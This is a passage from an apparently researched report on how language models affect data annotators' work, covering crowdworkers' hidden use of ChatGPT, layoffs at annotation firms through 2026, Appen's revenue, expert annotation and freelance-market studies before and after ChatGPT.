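Annotators can also automate their own work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for a study before ChatGPT existed. It attributed between 33% and 46% of the new summaries to a model, depending on the confidence threshold.

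With only 46 summaries, the confidence intervals for these two estimates together run from 20% to 61%. The logged keystrokes support the classifier, however, since it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up in July 2023, found similar levels of use on another platform, Prolific. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model for the same kind of task. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the rate was 27.6% without restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use models and showed them the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy.

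Summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40% against 31%), but they were also more alike. Using models therefore helps requesters who want good summaries, but makes the data unsuitable for those who want to learn how people summarise.

For a while, this kind of automation can raise a worker's income. The EPFL team estimated that a summary took four minutes, so $1 per summary works out to $15 an hour. If ChatGPT cut the time to one minute, the worker would earn $60 an hour as long as there were enough tasks. But as the team pointed out, a requester who will get ChatGPT's output anyway can probably get it more cheaply by asking ChatGPT directly.

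Hidden use of models also complicates comparisons between models and people, since some of the "human" labels may come from a model. This probably wasn't a large problem for Gilardi and colleagues, whose crowdworkers agreed with each other 56% of the time. They would have agreed far more often if most of them had been pasting in ChatGPT's labels.

Other workers use AI too little. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers with annotation experience on Upwork for a half-hour job categorising images. Workers chose a category, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They knew a human resources specialist would help decide which 30% of them would be offered the job again at double pay. For a randomly chosen control group, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. Others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched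 to the AI's answer.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They held back even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them on expected accuracy alone. Their worry about being judged for switching was reasonable, because when Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

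The order of the steps may explain why this seems to conflict with the evidence on anchoring. Almog's workers gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while someone checking pre-labelled images sees the model's answer first. Either way, the person adds less to the model's accuracy than they could, which weakens the requester's reason for paying them.

### From test scores to hours of work

Test results put rough bounds on the share of human labour that models could remove per label. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77% of items, so a requester who accepted every label on which they agreed would send the other 23% to people. The disputed items are probably harder. If they take twice as long as the average item, people would still work 46% of the original hours, and the models would remove 54% of the labour rather than 77%.

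The actual figure could be higher or lower than this bound. A requester who tolerates more errors might use one model and no people, while one who worries about errors that both models make would also have people check a sample of the labels the models agree on.

Knowing exactly how much labour models save isn't enough to determine how much work annotators will have. With 54% of the labour removed and a machine cost of 5% of the old price, the employment formula gives 26% more human work if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and 36% less if it is 0.5. Controlled tests can't distinguish between these outcomes because researchers decide how many labels to collect and whom to pay, so the tests don't measure requesters' demand for labels or annotators' hiring and income. Gilardi and colleagues predicted in 2023 that models could disrupt parts of the business of platforms such as Mechanical Turk,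 but testing that prediction requires records of what requesters bought and whom companies kept on.

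## Platform and company records: where annotation jobs have gone

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, about three and a half years after Gilardi and colleagues predicted that language models could disrupt its business. The closure is consistent with their prediction, but Amazon never said that automation was the reason. Most of the layoffs at annotation companies since 2022 are similarly hard to attribute to automation. It is usually clear that people lost work, and roughly when, but employers also cut jobs because a client left, because labour was cheaper elsewhere or, according to some workers, because staff had complained.

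### Mechanical Turk

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to label data for its own store, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Outside requesters then used it to buy labels, transcripts and survey answers for a few cents each. Krista Pawloski, now an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, started in 2008 by tagging photographs with as many keywords as possible. She recalls tagging a picture of a cloud with words such as "daylight" and "atmosphere" (In These Times, *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*). Current AI models can easily do that kind of work.

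The shutdown took about three months. Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, and on 25 August it posted a banner announcing that the platform would close in five weeks. The banner referred only to an "assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon named no official replacement. The closure also affected SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that customers used to set up labelling jobs and human reviews. Those customers can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers for either purpose, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon hasn't published anything on how many of them switched to a model and how many hired people elsewhere.

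Pawloski attributes Mechanical Turk's decline mostly to competition. She describes Amazon as "quietly divesting for years" while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took a larger share of the market. These companies also sell human labour, so a worker who moved from Mechanical Turk to Prolific in 2024 changed platforms but stayed in the occupation. TechRepublic puts more weight on AI taking over simple data tasks, though this is the writer's inference. Both explanations could be true if rivals won the AI-training work and models took some of the rest. The decline may also have reinforced itself, because once many workers were using language models, requesters who wanted human judgement had less reason to pay for it. Some customers stayed until the end, and Pawloski told CNBC that insurance and travel companies still relied on the platform and were scrambling to find alternatives.

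Nobody outside Amazon knows how many people lost income. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that count wasn't recent, and Amazon hasn't said how many were still active. In the worldwide estimate for registered online workers, only 2% earned more than trivial amounts. If the same share applied to Amazon's workers, about 10,000 people would have done so. The 2% comes from a mix of other platforms, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

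### Cuts with a plausible link to automation

Covalen, an outsourcing firm in Dublin, provides content moderation and annotation for Meta. It announced 420 job losses in November 2025, but redeployed about 100 of the affected staff during the consultation, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). On 27 April 2026, managers told workers that another 720 roles were at risk. The Journal reported that over 500 of these were in AI annotation, with the rest in content moderation, quality analysis and management. Covalen had about 2,000 staff in Dublin, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), so the second round threatened more than a third of them.

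Managers blamed "business conditions" and said performance was not the reason. In March, Meta had announced plans to use advanced AI systems and rely less on outside suppliers for content moderation, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*. A spokesperson repeated this after the April announcement. But those plans concerned moderation, and most of the threatened jobs were in annotation. Covalen's annotators train AI tools to respond to disturbing or illegal prompts, and Meta might need fewer of them once those tools work well. Cutting their jobs would then be an obvious way to save money, but neither company has confirmed this explanation.

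The Communications Workers' Union (CWU) says instead that Meta is cutting jobs and supplier contracts to pay for its AI spending. Meta had given its own employees a similar reason for cutting 10% of its workforce, saying the cuts would help offset its other investments. If Meta cancelled the work to save money, it could buy the work again when its budget allows, but a bigger budget won't bring back jobs that a model now does.

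Covalen offered only the redundancy pay Irish law requires, which is two weeks' pay for each year of service, with weekly pay capped at €600. Each year is therefore worth at most €1,200, and workers with less than two years' service get nothing. Staff representatives estimated that roughly 400 people in the second round would fall short of two years, 58 of them by only a few weeks, according to The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike*. Other outsourcing firms in Ireland, including Accenture and Genpact, have offered more than the legal minimum. In January, CWU (2026) accused Covalen of trying to dismiss some workers approaching two years' service to avoid paying them. Covalen said it was following the required consultation process. Its workers went on strike in January and May.

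The union also asked Meta to drop a six-month "cooling-off" period that applies to its other suppliers. If the period prevents former Covalen staff from joining those suppliers, it delays their return to the jobs where their experience is most useful.

Tesla's 2022 layoffs of image labellers seem to have had more to do with lower wages elsewhere and wider staff cuts than with automation. In late June 2022, the company closed an office in San Mateo, California, and laid off about 200 of its roughly 350 workers. Many were hourly staff who labelled images for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Electrek noted that Tesla was developing auto-labelling technology that could reduce the need for them. But *Tesla lays off about 200 Autopilot workers and closes a California office* (Ludlow and Hull, 2022) cites a source who said Tesla was still expanding its labelling teams in Buffalo, New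 York, where people did the same job for lower hourly pay. Tesla would have had little reason to do this if its models had already made the San Mateo labellers unnecessary. The company was also cutting staff more widely because its chief executive was worried about the economy.

Tesla probably moved much of the work to cheaper employees, although the prospect of auto-labelling may have made it less willing to keep an expensive office. The number of labellers at Tesla could have risen that year without helping anyone who lost a job in San Mateo.

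At GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, the people who lost work were more skilled. In August 2025 the company laid off over 200 people who rated and rewrote the output of Google's AI products. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a WIRED investigation into the case. One rater who asked why was told only of a "ramp-down" on the project. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically, which is the most direct evidence of replacement in any of these cases. But many workers believed the company was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions, and at least two filed complaints with the US labour relations board.

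Google's "super rater" programme had recruited writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees since 2023, and grew to as many as 2,000 people. If everyone dismissed was a super rater, GlobalLogic's cuts equalled about a tenth of the programme's peak size. Direct hires earned $28 to $32 an hour, while workers hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

A month later, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, dismissed at least 500 of the people who labelled and organised its training data. The company told them it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions", according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). Membership of the team's chat channel fell from over 1,500 to just above 1,000 in a few hours. xAI cut off their access to its systems immediately but promised to pay them until their contracts ended or 30 November,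 according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The next day it announced a tenfold increase in specialist tutors.

xAI's layoffs are the clearest case of an employer replacing generalists with experts. xAI didn't say whether models had taken over the generalists' tasks or whether it no longer wanted their data. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the team had added about 700 people since February, so the layoffs, made in one evening, reversed most of seven months' growth.

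Tutors' advertised pay ranged from $45 to $100 an hour. The specialist expansion may not have lasted either. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that xAI had paused specialist hiring by June 2026, though this is thin evidence from a minor outlet.

### Cuts with other causes

The largest cut with a firm number had no stated connection to automation. On 16 April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama gave six days' notice of redundancy to 1,108 workers in Nairobi who had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than seven weeks earlier, two Swedish newspapers had published workers' accounts of having to watch people undress and have sex. Meta ended the contract after these reports and said that Sama didn't meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses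 see* (2026). Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any failure, and Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers.

Meta sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025, over three times as many as the year before, so it may well be buying similar labels from another contractor, though that wouldn't help the workers in Nairobi. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* points out that Kenya's outsourcing firms depend on a few foreign technology companies, any of which can end a thousand jobs by moving one contract.

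Kenyan annotators had already lost a large platform, Scale AI's Remotasks. It emailed its Kenyan workers that it would stop operating there on 8 March 2024, but gave no specific reason (Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*). Gold reported for Computerworld that Remotasks also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan. According to CBS News, the Kenyan shutdown came as workers were starting to complain publicly about unpaid work. Scale AI later told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for all completed tasks. Rule breaches could explain why some people lost their accounts, but not why Remotasks left the country.

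In July 2025, Scale cut about 200 employees (14% of its staff) and 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI division too quickly. Google and OpenAI were also reportedly withdrawing their business because Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025). It isn't clear how many of the 700 were annotators. By September, Droege was describing Scale in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) as a growing company that was moving beyond data labelling. If Google moved its orders to another supplier, the total amount of annotation work may not have changed.

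| Case | Date | Workers affected | Reason given | Link to automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, San Mateo | June 2022 | About 200, many of them labellers | None for this office | Tesla was developing auto-labelling, but also hiring cheaper labellers in Buffalo |
| Remotasks, Kenya | March 2024 | Unknown | None at first; later, rule breaches | None known |
| Scale AI | July 2025 | 200 employees and 500 contractors | Expanded too quickly | None known; clients were leaving |
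| GlobalLogic | August 2025 | Over 200 raters | Project "ramp-down" | Documents suggested that an automatic rater was in training |
| xAI | September 2025 | At least 500 | Shift to specialists | Possible, but not stated |
| Covalen, first round | November 2025 | About 300 after redeployment | Not known | Possible, through Meta's use of AI |
| Covalen, second round | April 2026 | 720 at risk, over 500 of them annotators | "Business conditions" | Meta planned to automate moderation |
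| Sama, Nairobi | April 2026 | 1,108 | Meta ended its contract | None known |
| Mechanical Turk | September 2026 | Unknown | An "assessment" | Possible; rivals had also taken business |

The cases with numbers add up to roughly 3,700 people, assuming Covalen cut all 720 roles and counting everyone who left Scale. No employer in the table named auto-labelling as the reason. This is only weak evidence that auto-labelling wasn't involved, because a company can describe almost any loss of work as a change in business conditions.

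### Appen's revenue

Appen, an Australian company that sells annotation from a large crowd of contractors, publishes regular accounts that show its sales over several years. Its loss for the first half of 2023 widened to $43.3 million from $9.4 million a year earlier. The company blamed a slowdown in the technology industry and customers who were reconsidering their AI plans, according to Capital Brief's *Appen shares plunge after weak results, outlook*. Google then ended its contract, and revenue for 2024 fell 14% to $234.3 million, as Capital Brief's *Appen trims full-year loss as AI projects boost revenue* reports.

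Appen's revenue in 2025 was $230.8 million. *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) reports this as growth of 4.5%, which matches a comparison with 2024 revenue excluding revenue from Google. Compared with total 2024 revenue, it fell by 1.5%.

Sales then rose 17% to $119.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026), but all the growth came from the China division, which includes Japan and Korea. Appen's *Directors’ report* (2026) shows that sales rose 80% to $76.2 million in that division and fell 27% to $43.7 million everywhere else. An annotator who works in English or Swahili probably gains little from new contracts in China. But the decline elsewhere may have ended, since sales outside the China division grew 20% between the first and second quarters. The list of recent results in Quartr's *Appen (APX) H1 2024 earnings summary* also attributes a 34%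 rise in third-quarter revenue to growth in both divisions.

Even a full recovery in sales might not restore the hours of human work. Appen (2026) told investors in July that it was expanding its use of AI in its own operations and saw an opportunity to cut costs. The size of its crowd isn't a good measure of employment either. Appen advertises more than a million contractors in its *Annual Report* (2026), but dividing its entire 2025 revenue among them would give each about $230.

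### The growth of expert annotation

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At that rate, it pays out more in two months than Appen's revenue for all of 2025. Mercor began as a recruitment platform matching technology firms with engineers overseas. It changed its business after AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, 凤凰网 reports, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025.

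The payments average about $133 per contractor per day, or $930 a week. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in an advertisement that led one applicant to Mercor, this would be about 21 hours of work a week. Actual hours vary enormously, but the total shows that developers still spend heavily on human judgement. Given this spending, xAI's switch to specialists and the closure of Mechanical Turk, the most likely interpretation of these records is a shift from routine work to expert work.

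Other companies' claims are as hard to use as Labelbox's membership figure. Scale advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI promotes its Supreme Court litigators, senior McKinsey project leaders and musicians with platinum records. Companies have also advertised for a wider range of recruits, including chefs, private detectives, police sergeants, rental-counter clerks and an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers.

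Many of the workers 凤凰网 interviewed had come from occupations that AI had damaged. Chris used to write episodes for a television company, which then began drafting them with ChatGPT. Ernest was an online tutor until his employer replaced him with a chatbot. He now listens to short recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marks when each speaker starts and stops, to the millisecond. Some routine labelling like this evidently survives alongside the expert work, but former crowdworkers have to compete for it with people like Ernest.

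Expert projects can end as suddenly as any other annotation work. One screenwriter heard for five weeks in a row that a paused project was about to restart, and Chris went months without work between periods of frantic activity. Almost everyone interviewed said that requirements grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. One worker's third project had harder tasks than her first but paid $8 an hour less. Another's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

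A shorter time limit can reduce pay even if the hourly rate stays the same. Suppose a company pays $45 an hour, but only up to the limit. If the limit drops from eight hours to three and a half, the most a worker can earn per task falls from $360 to $157.50. A worker who needs five hours to finish the task then earns $31.50 an hour. Chris similarly turned off the timer and finished tasks unpaid because he was afraid of losing his place on the project.

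Interruptions also make it hard to convert headcounts into jobs. If 30,000 people work in a given week but each finds work only one week in three, 90,000 people depend on the platform and none has a steady job. A company could report a growing workforce while the average contractor was getting less work.

### Missing totals and comparisons

Adding up company records doesn't give a total for the occupation, because the records count some people more than once and miss crowdworkers who find fewer tasks. The 3,700 losses in the table could therefore be a small fraction of the true number, though some of the people counted may have found similar work within weeks.

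These records also don't show what happens to annotators after they leave. A study of how individuals recover would need former annotators' earnings before and after they lost the work. Some of the earlier data may soon be harder to obtain, because Mechanical Turk workers can see their transaction history only until 28 January 2027.

To measure the effect of automation, researchers also have to estimate how many annotators would have had work without it. Suppose a company with 1,000 annotators would have grown to 1,500, but stays at 1,000 because it uses auto-labelling. It lays nobody off, but there are 500 fewer jobs than there would have been. At another company, 500 people lose their jobs because a client moves its contract to a rival, which hires 500 others. A list of layoffs would include only the second company, where automation wasn't the cause. Finding the first kind of loss means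 comparing work that models can do with similar work that they can't.

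## Studies of freelance markets before and after ChatGPT

Several research teams have studied freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little warning, so researchers can compare work that it does well with work that it does badly, before and after that date. Freelance markets should also react early because, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out, clients on Upwork buy short projects and can stop buying them, whereas ordinary employment contracts are rigid and cover a mix of tasks.

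### How the comparison works

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 writing posts and 500 video-editing posts a week before ChatGPT's release, and 700 and 450 a week afterwards. Writing posts fell by 30%, but video-editing posts fell too, by 10%, perhaps because clients had less money. If writing posts would have fallen by 10% without ChatGPT, there would have been 900. The actual 700 is 22% lower, which is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. This method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers usually do it in logarithms, where $\ln 0.7 - \ln 0.9 = -0.25$, which is a fall of 22%.

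The estimate assumes that AI tools did not change demand for video editing, the comparison group. The true effect on writing is larger than 22% if AI tools also reduced demand for video editing, and smaller if clients spent the money they saved on writers on videos instead. Researchers can check that the two groups moved together before the release, but this doesn't prove that they would have kept doing so without it.

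### Writing and translation

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed 1.2 million job posts on a large unnamed platform. Over the eight months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts for writing, software and engineering jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for "manual-intensive" jobs, which were data entry, audio services and video services. The fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. Three other statistical methods gave falls of 21% to 32% for writing. Clients on this platform award as few as a quarter of the jobs they post, so the fall in paid work could be larger or smaller than the fall in posts.

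Data entry is the most interesting category for annotators because it is the closest to their work and Demirci and colleagues put it in the comparison group. They justified this with an index of exposure to language models, which researchers had built by surveying Mechanical Turk workers. But the average log number of data-entry posts fell by 0.24, the same as for engineering posts, while audio and video posts each fell by 0.07. Comparing data entry with audio and video gives a relative fall of about 16%. This is crude, since video work may have been growing for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT did reduce data-entry posts, the study's main estimates are too small.

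Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used finer categories, grouping over three million posts into 116 skill clusters. GPT-4o labelled each cluster as substitutable by language models, complementary to them or unaffected, and people checked the labels. Posts in the 12 substitutable clusters fell by 7% after ChatGPT's release, but by 25% relative to the unaffected clusters, which were growing. Most of the estimated effect is therefore growth that writers and translators missed out on. The losses were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59%, and posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%.

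Other studies follow freelancers instead of job posts. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, matched translators with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings. They found that translators accepted 9% fewer translation jobs a month and earned 30% less from them. The earnings figure is unreliable because translators in the full sample accepted no translation work in about four months out of five. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to add a small amount to every value before taking logs, and the resulting percentage depends heavily on how many people went from earning something to earning nothing. When the comparison group was constructed differently, jobs fell by 5% and earnings by 15%.

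The smallest estimates come from Hui, Reshef and Zhou's 2024 study of employment histories on Upwork. It found that freelancers offering writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, according to *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). The gap between 2% and 30% is large, but the studies measure different things and may cover different platforms. All of them find that freelancers lost work in writing or translation.

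Experience didn't protect translators. Qiao and colleagues found that translators with above-average experience on the platform lost about 14% of their jobs, while those with less lost about 4%. They suggest that ChatGPT made experience less valuable, or that experienced translators anticipated the decline and left. These explanations have opposite implications for how well translators recovered, since someone who leaves early for a better job isn't worse off. The platform's data don't show which explanation is right.

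### Programming and data work

The results for programming conflict. Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall in software job posts, but Qiao and colleagues found that web developers accepted 6% more jobs than comparable construction designers.

Qiao and colleagues also counted all completed hires in eleven other markets from January 2022 to October 2023. Hires fell by 24% in professional and business writing and by 18% in language tutoring and interpretation, relative to construction design. They rose by 23% in data mining and management and by 14% in "community management and tagging", which sounds closer to annotation than any other market in these studies. The researchers attribute the gains to ChatGPT making freelancers more productive.

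This is hard to accept because photography gained 29%, more than any other pure "winner" except project management, which gained about the same, and it is not obvious how a text chatbot would have helped photographers that much. Construction design may instead have lagged behind the other markets for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. If it did, and ChatGPT had no effect on photography, correcting for this would turn the 23% gain in data mining into a loss of about 4%, and the 14% gain in tagging into a loss of about 11%. Photography isn't necessarily a better comparison group than construction design, but the estimated gains clearly depend on which one is used.

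Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that demand fell in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The number of freelancers competing for that work also fell, but by less, so competition for each job increased. For example, suppose 100 jobs attract 1,000 bids. If jobs fall by 30% and bids by 10%, the average job attracts 12.9 bids instead of 10. Demirci and colleagues measured an 8.6% rise in bids per job.

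Competition increased most in programming. ChatGPT made it easier for people from other fields to write code, and programming jobs paid an average of $345, compared with $239 for other jobs. Freelancers who moved into programming benefited, but most of the movement came from people who already had high ratings and earned more per bid.

| Study | Period | Affected work | Comparison | Outcome | Relative change |
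|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021 to July 2023 | Writing; software; engineering | Data entry, audio, video | Job posts | −30%; −21%; −10% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021 to September 2023 | 12 substitutable skill clusters | 45 unaffected clusters | Job posts | −25% |
| Qiao and colleagues | May 2022 to October 2023 | Translators; web developers | Construction designers | Jobs accepted per worker | −9%; +6% |
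| Liu and colleagues | September 2021 to August 2023 | Work most exposed to language models | Less exposed work | Demand, supply and bids per job | Demand fell more than supply; bids per job rose |

None of the four studies names its platform, so some of them may be using the same one.

### The inflection point

Qiao and colleagues propose that every occupation goes through two phases. At first, each improvement in AI helps freelancers (the "honeymoon phase"), but beyond an inflection point each improvement hurts them (the "substitution phase"). On this view, translators had already passed their inflection point in 2022 and web developers hadn't yet reached theirs.

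In their model, $n$ freelancers sell the same service, and AI can do a share $a$ of the tasks involved. A job costs a freelancer $c$ in effort without AI and $(1-a)c$ with it. The price is $S(a) - bQ$, where $Q$ is the total number of jobs done and $S(a)$ represents how much clients want to hire people. $S(a)$ falls as $a$ rises, because more clients use AI directly. When each freelancer chooses the most profitable amount of work, given what the others do, each does

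$$q = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{b(n+1)}$$

An improvement in AI lowers the cost of a job at the rate $c$ and reduces $S$ at the rate $-S'(a)$. Work per freelancer grows as long as $c$ is larger than $-S'(a)$. The researchers assume that clients switch slowly at first and then faster, as they share tips and companies develop specialised software, so $-S'(a)$ eventually overtakes $c$.

For example, with $S(a) = 100 - 50a^2$, $c = 40$, $b = 1$ and nine freelancers, each freelancer does 6 jobs without AI. This rises to 6.8 when AI can do 40% of the tasks, which is the inflection point, then falls to 6 at 80% and 5 at 100%.

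Freelancers in this example earn less even during the honeymoon. The price falls from 46 to 30.8 by the inflection point, so each freelancer's revenue falls from 276 to about 209. They are better off only because the work takes much less effort. The model also holds the number of freelancers constant. If two more join at the inflection point, each freelancer does 5.7 jobs, fewer than before AI arrived. The entry into programming that Liu and colleagues found could therefore cancel out the benefit to existing programmers.

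To test the idea, the researchers treated the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second shock. If they are right, a market that lost from the first release should not gain from the second, and none of the 13 markets did both. But only three markets had lost from the first release, and one of those losses was too small to distinguish from zero. If each of the three were equally likely to gain or lose from the second release, all three would lose again one time in eight. The evidence that other markets crossed the inflection point when GPT-4 arrived is also weak. For example, the estimated effect of GPT-4 on contract lawyers' jobs was only −0.5%, well within the margin of error.

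The model is still useful for thinking about annotators. A crowdworker who secretly uses ChatGPT to write summaries faster is in the honeymoon phase until the requester uses ChatGPT directly. But the assumption that $S(a)$ only falls may be wrong for annotation, because better AI attracts investment, and developers spend some of it on human data. Annotators could then lose work, gain it and lose it again. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis can't be used to make quantitative predictions, so annotators can't use it to predict when they will reach the inflection point.

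### After 2023

The main estimates end within eleven months of ChatGPT's release, which is too soon to tell whether the losses were temporary. More recent data show no sign of recovery in writing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, found that content writing's share of Upwork posts fell by nearly a third, from 1.84% in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% a year later. The share for data entry and transcription fell by about a fifth, from 1.39% to 1.09%.

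These figures are shares of all posts, with no comparison group, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. From early 2023 to late 2025, the categories of work that people often used ChatGPT for tended to lose share and the others tended to gain it, but 20 of the 63 categories didn't fit this pattern. Both companies also have an interest in showing that AI and freelancing can coexist.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked firms' spending through Ramp, the expense-management company where he works. More than half of the firms that bought work on freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers cut this spending the most, and spent only $0.03 more on OpenAI and Anthropic for every dollar they cut.

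That doesn't mean three cents of spending on AI replaced a dollar of labour. Many firms buy freelance work for a single project and would have stopped anyway, and those spending unusually heavily in 2022 had the most room to cut back. Stevens also found that the heaviest users' spending was already following a different pattern in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The three cents also excludes any extra pay for employees who used AI to take over the work.

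### What this means for annotation

None of these studies measures posts for annotation or microtasks separately. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mention data labelling as a form of platform work, but the freelance studies they review cover translation, writing, programming and design. For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi, who reported growing competition. Many annotators also live in Nairobi, but the study covers writing, virtual assistance, transcription and web development, and its definition of knowledge work excludes image tagging.

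The results for writing probably apply best to routine text labelling. Both involve short, self-contained tasks with written instructions, and a model can do the whole task. Teutloff and colleagues found the largest losses in the shortest jobs, and most annotation tasks take far less than a week. Today's much stronger models could easily cause a larger fall in the same kind of work than the 25% relative fall caused by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

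For other annotation, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. ChatGPT's success increased demand for work that goes into building AI. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, posts for developing AI chatbots nearly tripled and those for machine learning rose by 24%. Demand for people to rate chatbot answers may have risen for the same reason, while models were also learning to do the rating. A difference-in-differences study of all annotation around November 2022 would combine these effects, and could find no change even if many crowdworkers had lost their income to newly hired experts. Comparing labelling tasks on one platform, such as sentiment labelling in English and in a language that models handle badly, would be more informative.

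A freelancer facing more competition can bid lower or offer a different service, but annotators on crowdwork platforms usually take tasks at a price the requester has set. They are therefore more likely to see fewer tasks or lower rates, and studies that count bids would miss both.

### Displaced freelancers as competitors

Freelancers who lose work may look for annotation jobs, as some of the writers and tutors in 凤凰网's reporting did. If even a small share of a large occupation does this, competition for jobs in a smaller one can rise sharply. For example, if 100,000 people write for a living online and 5% of them apply to annotation projects that employ 20,000 people, those projects get 5,000 extra applicants, or one for every four existing workers.

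No study has counted these moves, but Liu and colleagues' evidence on programming makes them plausible. It also suggests that mostly stronger freelancers will move. They would probably compete hardest for the better-paid tasks, such as writing model answers and grading chatbot responses, which are also the tasks that crowdworkers who have lost labelling work would most want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiu and others which found that freelancers more exposed to AI aimed their bids at higher-value contracts, though skills specific to their old field limited how far they could move.

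Extra applicants make it easier for companies to cut pay and replace anyone who leaves, but they don't change how many labels developers want. Annotation could therefore keep the same number of workers while the original annotators earn less. The falling rates that expert annotators describe are consistent with this, but companies could also have cut rates because the tasks had become less valuable to them.

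## Surveys and interviews: what annotators earn and what they fall back on

Annotators who work in spare evenings can absorb a fall in tasks or rates more easily than those who rely on the income. Platform records rarely distinguish the two groups, so surveys and interviews are the main evidence on the size of each. The samples are small, and nearly all the participants were still annotating, but the results consistently suggest that many annotators are well educated, earn little and would struggle to replace the income.

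### Pay and hours

The most detailed recent survey covers Egypt. Between May and September 2024, Raymond and colleagues posted an Arabic questionnaire as a task on the crowdwork platforms Microworkers and Clickworker, and received 639 complete responses. Respondents worked 12.3 hours a week on average and earned about $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the average Egyptian hourly rate of $1.01. Their platform income averaged $59 a month, compared with a minimum wage of about $147. A few high earners pull up the average platform income, as nearly half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while 4% had earned more than $300.

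*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. But two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid for that time. A worker with median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns an average of $11.76 an hour over the 37 hours.

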